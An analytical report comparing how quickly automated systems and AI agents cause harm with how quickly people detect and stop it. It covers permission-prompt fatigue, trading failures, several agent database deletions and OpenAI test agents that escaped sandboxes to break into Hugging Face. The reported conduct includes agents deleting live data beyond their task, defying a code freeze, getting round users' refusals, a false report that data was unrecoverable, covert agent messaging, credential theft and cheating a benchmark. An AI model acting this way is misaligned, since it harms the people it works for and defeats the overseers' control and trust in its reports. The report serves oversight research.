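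Consumers may also have fewer ways to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that browser agents offered little opportunity to intervene during a task. Two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, offered none once the user had given the instruction. Twelve of the 30 either gave users no way to monitor usage or notified them only when they reached a limit. An email or a non-refundable purchase can do harm within seconds, so a user who checks only the result will be too late.

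### Why people stop reading the prompts

Asking a person to confirm each step should protect against all of this if the person reviews requests carefully enough to notice, for example, that a spelling correction doesn't require access to a server. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier figure from one vendor was 93 per cent.

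A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, through a research firm, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

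Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

This looks like the decline Mackworth found with his clock, although the testers performed far worse than his volunteers, who had nothing to do except watch, while a programmer sees each prompt as an interruption of other work. The decline is less certain than it seems because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

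The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. And Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, called auto mode, that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Commenting on the change in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of approving actions but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

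A preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found a similar pattern with less extreme numbers. Participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on the permission system. The rate was highest among people who had written their own rules beforehand. Their rules had already dealt with some actions before any prompt appeared, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made them careless. But people who have written rules may well assume that any action they are still asked to approve is safe.

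*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people who use agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. An agent can therefore keep a permission that its user granted only to dismiss a prompt.

Reviews can fail because of uninformative prompts as well as fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may ask permission to run a file called setup.py, which sounds routine, but even an alert user can't tell from the prompt what the file will do.

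Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. An employee whose manager has refused several times will usually understand that the manager objects to the result and not just the method.

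*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if human approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings state. This is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A firm whose reviewers approve everything within two seconds, for example, should assume that its agents act alone. The paper suggests measuring real autonomy by recording how long reviewers take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice deliberate errors in test proposals.

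People look harder at larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than a perceived danger. Still, a supervisor with limited attention would probably do better to review one plan than a hundred commands. But the agent may depart from the plan, and a user who approved it at 6 p.m. might not find out until morning.

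### When the work outgrows the reviewers

As people stop approving each action, they do more of their checking at the end, when the agent delivers its work. They also have much more to check. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that the code each of its engineers contributed per day in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae in October. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

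Suppose an engineer spent one hour a day reviewing code in 2024. Reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take 45 hours a day. If the engineer did nothing but review for eight hours a day, 18 per cent of the code would get that care. If each error did as much damage as before, then under the formula for random checks the expected loss before detection would be 5.6 times the 2024 level, or 45 times if the engineer still reviewed for only an hour.

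The real change is probably smaller. Agents may write longer code than people for the same purpose, and automated tests catch many faults before a person sees them. Code per engineer also includes the output of every agent the engineer runs, so it does not measure the effect of replacing one employee with one agent.

Jellyfish's data come closer to measuring that. In long turns with little human involvement, the agent added an average of about 11,800 net lines of code. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reviewing them would take almost 30 hours. Such a turn might have taken the agent an hour or two. In long turns with close supervision, the agent added only about 1,000 lines, which would take two and a half hours to review at the same pace.

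Users may supervise more closely when the work is delicate and needs less code, so the difference does not prove that supervision reduces output. Jellyfish Research classified 83 per cent of the longest turns as lightly supervised, but it measured how much of the time the user was active, so a person who watched in silence would count as absent. Even so, the turns in which users took the least part produced the most code. A user who was away has to work through that code from the beginning, without the understanding they would have gained by following the work as it happened.

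Other kinds of work may be harder to check than code. A programmer can run a test to see whether a change works, but a lawyer has no such test for a contract. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The amount of output has also grown. Johnston and colleagues report that between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role went from one page of AI output to the equivalent of thirteen, and the median researcher to more than fifty. Much of this text isn't meant to be read, since it includes the agent's working steps.

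Late review can still be safe if the work has no effect until someone accepts it. Programmers usually keep an agent's changes apart from the live product until a person approves them, so an agent can write 11,800 faulty lines overnight without harming anyone. The danger is that a reviewer facing 30 hours of reading approves the changes after ten minutes. Payments, emails and commands on a live database take effect before anyone reviews them, unless the employer adds an approval step.

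## Case reports: failures over in seconds or minutes

The usage data show how long agents run unwatched, but reports of individual failures show what happens when one goes wrong. The most thorough reports come from financial regulators, because trading programs were outpacing people years before AI agents existed. These programs follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, but they too worked very fast, with authority over large sums, while people tried to stop them.

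### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the failure and described it step by step in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight added new code to the router and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician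 copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight did not require a second person to do so.

When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own.

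Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where it came from because the account collected leftover trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nobody used the 97 emails to diagnose the problem.

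Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have taken 44 seconds to lose the $7.5 million that another software error had cost the firm in October 2011. The positions and losses probably grew somewhat more slowly in the first minute, because more servers joined in later.

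Most of the damage came from the speed of the trading. A human trader making one trade every ten seconds would have needed almost seven years of trading days to make 4 million trades. A person could have built up the same position faster with a few enormous orders, but Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the router. It had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The SEC said the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

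The missing limit also mattered, because a router that stopped at $2 million would have done little harm at any speed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reported their findings in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

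At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.

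At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. In the meantime, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' prices shortly before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

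The five-second trading pause was hardly long enough for a person to read an alert, but it gave buyers time to place new orders. It worked without anyone knowing why prices were falling, whereas Knight's engineers searched for a cause first. US regulators later introduced broader trading halts.

The fund company had once made a sale of the same size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, and it took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes, so it was at least 15 times as fast. The two sales differed in more than speed, because the earlier method also took account of price and because worries about Greek government debt had already made the market nervous on 6 May. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through large orders he did not intend to fill, so the sale was probably not the only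 cause.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although it cites a survey in which over 80 per cent of US retail advisers attributed the turmoil mainly to "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". The study found that high-frequency traders behaved in the same way on 6 May as on the three days before, so the same speed had done no comparable harm until someone added a very large sale with no limit on price.

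### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it found that a login credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live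 database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

He doesn't say exactly when he noticed, but he says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. He therefore took no more than ten minutes to notice, but by then it was too late to stop any of the damage.

News reports often describe the result as a 30-hour outage. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, writes of 30 hours of chaos. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and his writing the post. His customers were already working again by then, using a three-month-old backup. But on Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment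 records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. Crane and Cooper both said publicly that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Railway had kept separate backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Most of the delay was therefore the time it took to reach someone who knew about the backups and could use them. If Railway had restored the data on Friday afternoon, the rental firms might have operated normally on Saturday.

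Railway's account supports much of Crane's. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command and that the token stored on the user's computer gave access to everything in the account. The two disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

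Crane's account is the only source for the nine seconds, the ten minutes, the course of the agent's task, and the "confession" that made the story famous, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession, which Crane treats as testimony, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The confession does suggest that the agent had instructions against destructive commands, and Crane says its wording matches Cursor's published rules and his own.

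This loss happened mainly because the token granted far more authority than its purpose required and Railway ran the command without asking for confirmation. Speed contributed little, since an employee with the same token could have sent the same command just as quickly and lost the same data.

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds. Commands sent directly by a program took effect at once, on the assumption that whoever wrote the program had intended them. An agent fits neither arrangement well, because it sends commands as a program does but decides what to do as it goes along.

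Another customer had lost a volume the same way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a company employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that this was documented. PocketOS was luckier, perhaps because Crane's post drew millions of views.

After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands. That delay would have given Crane almost two days to cancel the deletion. The wholesaler's supervisor, who reads the log on Monday at nine, would still have been too late, because a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon.

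### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin discovered the deletion only when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether the agent had deleted the database "between my last session and now". According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent first told Lemkin that the database had worked at his last login and now appeared empty, then admitted to running a command without permission because it had "panicked". Nobody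 has published the time of the deletion, so it could have gone unnoticed for anywhere from minutes to a night.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that he could not restore it. This was false, and by 19 July he had recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statement. A false report like this can delay recovery, and someone who believed it might have thrown away the remaining copies.

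Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. The amount of work lost is less certain. Several headlines repeated a phrase from the agent's output, "months of work in seconds", but SaaStr says the deletion came after nine days of work on the project. Unless the records were much older than the app, "months" was an exaggeration.

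Lemkin's freeze was an instruction and did not change what the agent could do. He repeated it eleven times in capital letters, and the agent kept its access to the live data throughout. Lemkin had not realised that Replit used a single database for development and for real customers. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

The agent's access was again the deciding factor, and any employee with the same access could have run the command. Masad responded by separating the development database from the live one, so the agent's ordinary work could no longer reach customers' data. Nonstop operation may have played a part, because the deletion apparently happened while Lemkin was away. But if the deletion took seconds, as the agent reported, his presence would probably not have prevented it.

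### Agents that reported their own mistakes

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, then correct and test the copies without touching the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that the developer had divided the work into eleven tasks and that the first ten went well. In the last one, the agent had to clear out and rebuild a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the developer's working files. The agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 of the developer's working files. Only about 7,300 files should have been deleted. The agent also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore earlier versions.

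All this took less than two minutes. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds, which is about 540 files a second. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The only original source is a Reddit post no longer online, so the numbers should be treated with some caution.

Speed mattered more here than at PocketOS because the damage grew with every file. A person emptying the 614 folders by hand, at ten seconds each, would have needed an hour and 42 minutes and might have recognised the working files in the first folder. But the fair comparison is with a person using the same tools, and many programmers would have cleared the test folder with a single command, which can follow such links just as fast if it doesn't check for them.

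*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar mistake from July 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live system for a test system. The agent reported the loss itself and said it was at fault. Backups saved only part of the data.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. The Replit agent's false statements fit this description, but these two agents did what a good employee would have done. An agent that reports a mistake at once can cut detection time to seconds, but it can't bring back files it has already deleted.

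Some failures are small. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk in place of about 400 megabytes of data. The user later marked the problem solved without saying whether the data had come back. Railway says its agent asks the user to review every destructive change first. Both accounts could be true if the user approved a change without seeing what it would do, as many people in the studies of permission prompts did.

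### The times compared

In the table, harm time ends when the data is gone or the loss has become large, even if someone later recovers the data.

| Case | Harm time | Detection time | Response time | Authority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Under a minute, at the average rate of loss | A few minutes at most | Most of the 45 minutes | Access to the stock market, with no working limit on the total position |
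| Flash crash, futures market, 2010 | About 13 minutes | About 13 minutes, by an automatic mechanism | Immediate five-second pause | A $4.1 billion sale with no limit on price or time |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | At most 10 minutes | None, as the deletion was complete | Everything in the company's hosting account |
| Replit, 2025 | Seconds, according to the agent | Unknown, found at the next session | None, as the deletion was complete | The live database, despite the freeze |
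| Claude Code, September 2026 | Under 2 minutes | About 2 minutes, reported by the agent | None, as the deletion was complete | The test folder and all files its links led to |

The main problem in most of these cases was the speed of the damage, not slow detection. Knight's staff saw the trouble at once, Crane needed ten minutes at most, and Claude Code reported its own mistake. These times are very short compared with the twelve months that a typical fraud lasts, but the damage took even less time.

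At Knight's average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. At PocketOS, no response could have been fast enough once the agent had sent the command. Even if Crane had been watching the screen, he would have had to understand the command and stop the agent before it acted. A narrower token, a delay before deletion, or a backup that he could find and restore quickly would have protected him.

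Nonstop operation contributed heavily to the wholesaler's loss but played little part in the failures in the table. Knight's router and the mutual fund's program both failed during trading hours, and the PocketOS agent failed on a Friday afternoon. A failure that takes seconds can finish even while staff are at work. Nonstop operation matters more for slower damage, such as a long series of wrong payments, which is also less likely to produce a dramatic news story.

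Damage can seem irreversible at first and later be undone. Lemkin and Crane both believed for a time that they had lost their data for good, but both got it back. The exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of the flash crash, while Knight had to bear its losses. When harm can be undone, its severity depends partly on how long recovery takes, which can be much longer than the failure itself. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds and was without it for about two days.

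### What the reports leave out

These cases can't show how often agents fail in this way. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases, but the larger problem is that nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. The failure rate would be about one in 53,000 if there were ten million runs, and about one in 530 if there were a hundred thousand. Many failures also go unreported, because a company gains little by announcing that it gave an agent too much access.

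The published reports are a biased selection. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season, and its *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described the loss of a year's lecture notes. If an agent tries to delete a database and its user refuses the confirmation request, the incident is unlikely to be covered. News reports therefore describe mostly cases with a negative intervention margin, and can't show how often supervision works.

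Employees delete databases by mistake too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other firms' code, was working late on a database problem and ran a deletion command on the wrong server. He noticed and stopped it after a second or two, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left. Several of GitLab's backup methods had failed, and the company permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database. Even that quick a reaction was too late, which supports the view that speed mattered little at PocketOS. Like the PocketOS agent, the engineer was authorized to delete live data with one command and no confirmation step.

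Such a case shows that an employee can do the same damage, but not whether employees do it more or less often than agents. To find out, we would need to count the destructive mistakes each makes per thousand database changes, given the same access and kind of work. An employer would also want to know how many of those mistakes a second person or an automatic check caught in time.

The agents in these reports also worked alone on one company's systems, and their failures were over before anyone could study them in progress. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, involved hundreds of agents.

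## A case in detail: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This failure built up over two months, and OpenAI's staff saw several warnings in that time, whereas the database deletions in the previous section were over before anyone could react.

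Both companies have published detailed accounts, and there is also a partly independent one. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining about 1,300 records of individual agents. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove unpublished information. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. All times below are in UTC.

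### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents could still use Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required documents it could not open without the internet. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and Artifactory became an unplanned message board.

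On 26 May, agents found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage of the problem in July did not know about the message board or its importance.

Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Network scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill.

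Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders recognised that agents had taken control of the program. OpenAI shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

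Security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined. By that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the old board existed. It thinks this training probably made the idea of using Artifactory this way more obvious to the model, an effect that erasing the messages would not have undone.

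### The break-in

Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym tasks that may have no solution. They looked for ways to cheat, and some thought Hugging Face might hold useful material. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The break-in followed that weekend. The table combines times from OpenAI's technical report with two from Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises. A cluster is a group of computers managed as one system.

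| Time | What the agents had reached | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returned internal settings | – |
| Saturday, 05:04 | Live credentials were on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
| Saturday, 16:07 | An agent ran its first command on a live server | 11.5 hours |
| Saturday, 22:43 | A stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours |
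| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copied private source code | 44 hours |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off access | 58 hours |

OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from one server to administrative access across several clusters. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they obtained the decisive credential in under seven hours. OpenAI's longer figure probably includes further steps early on Sunday, when agents gained control of machines in other clusters.

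Hugging Face's intervention margin depends on what counts as serious harm. Detection and response together took 58 hours from the first leak. If the serious harm was the loss of live credentials, the harm time was 26 minutes and the margin was about minus 57 hours. If it was the theft of source code, the margin was minus 13 hours. To prevent that theft, Hugging Face would have had to notice and stop the agents between early Saturday and just after midnight on Monday, a period when many offices are empty.

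The agents gained access to far more than they damaged. They ran commands on 41 live servers and copied four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software. It still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

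None of this helped the agents. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents on it had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers.

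The attack had already weakened by accident when Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the one that had run the first command on a live server and then directed many of the others. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. The remaining agents still copied the source code almost a day later. The damage might have been worse if the stopped agents had kept working until Monday afternoon.

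### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Agents were now breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems, but nobody had yet connected this with Hugging Face. On Monday OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*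 that this is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attacker.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them a week after the attack had ended. If another employer's agent harms a company, that company may likewise notice before the employer does, although only the employer can switch the agent off.

### How long detection took

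Detection time starts with the first divergent act, and several acts in this case could qualify. For each one, the table gives the time until OpenAI's staff next saw something wrong with their agents, and the time until 20 July, when they recognized the connection to Hugging Face.

| Starting point | Until staff next saw a warning | Until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get round the internet block, 8 May | 18 days | 73 days |
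| First note to other agents, 12 May | 14 days | 69 days |
| Internet access, 26 May | Around the same day | 55 days |
| Administrator rights over Artifactory, 26 June | About a day | 24 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 11.5 days | 12 days |
| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 9 days |

The answer therefore ranges from about a day to more than ten weeks. It could be longer, because OpenAI lists a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 91 days before the connection. But OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May, and a file with no known purpose is weak evidence of a divergent act.

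This comparison counts a problem as detected only when someone who can respond recognises it, whereas the shortest figures count any warning that a member of staff saw. The on-call staff on 27 June had the facts and could have recommended stopping the test, but didn't think it necessary. By the stricter standard, OpenAI detected the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July and the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, each after nine days.

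Seventy-three days is much shorter than the twelve months a typical workplace fraud lasts, and the agents did most of the harm outside OpenAI in a single weekend.

### Raised, understood, acted on

Warnings did reach people at OpenAI, but the people who received them either did not act or acted on only part of the problem.

| Warning | What staff understood | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, an internal team's observation | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had forbidden internet access | Nothing that reached the leaders who handled the July outage |
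| 27 June, network scanning | Agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network | Let the test continue |
| 5 July, after the outage | Agents had administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt it and resumed tests two days later |
| 19 July, unusual activity | Agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the tests after five and a half hours |

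The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Only one team knew at the time. On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the response still did not understand that it existed or what it meant. A company can fail to detect a problem even when its employees have all the necessary facts between them, because no single person has them all.

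A faster alarm would have changed little on 27 June, since the existing one went off about a day after the agents gained administrator rights. The decision to let the test continue gave them another week. On 29 June they gained the ability to run their own programs inside Artifactory, which they kept until the outage. Stopping the test might not have prevented the attack in July, because OpenAI would probably have run the same test again later, with a model that had already learned to use the message board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

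On 5 July people closed the route agents had used to become administrators and removed the credential that the sandboxes shared, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for one another and for a way out. Agents found new ways to do both within three days of the rebuild.

On 19 July an alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of a machine outside their assigned environment and created an administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the stolen secrets as part of the breach of OpenAI but does not mention that the agents read them more than two and a half hours after the alert.

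The response continued after OpenAI stopped those tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The response therefore took five and a half hours if measured until OpenAI began stopping the tests, or ten days if measured until the last related model stopped.

Similarly, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been weaker.

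OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had similar monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they didn't. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

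### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 02:28 on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. Over those 108 hours they averaged 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The wholesaler's agent deleted entries more than twice as fast. The true rate in the Hugging Face case was higher, because the records came from a single outside computer that the agents had taken over. The count also combines the actions of many agents, so it doesn't measure the speed of any one of them.

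A person entering one command a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than seven weeks to take 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and a skilled attacker might have skipped many of them. Hugging Face thinks a capable person could have found the same weaknesses. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces passages in which the company argues that the volume of attempts made the difference. The agents could try thousands of dead ends, return to old leads and switch to another route whenever one closed.

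The volume of the agents' activity made them easier to detect at OpenAI, where it crashed Artifactory on 4 July and exposed their control of it. It made them harder to detect at Hugging Face, where thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked.

The pace also varied greatly. The table gives the recovered actions for each day, as noze reports them.

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
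|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 6% |

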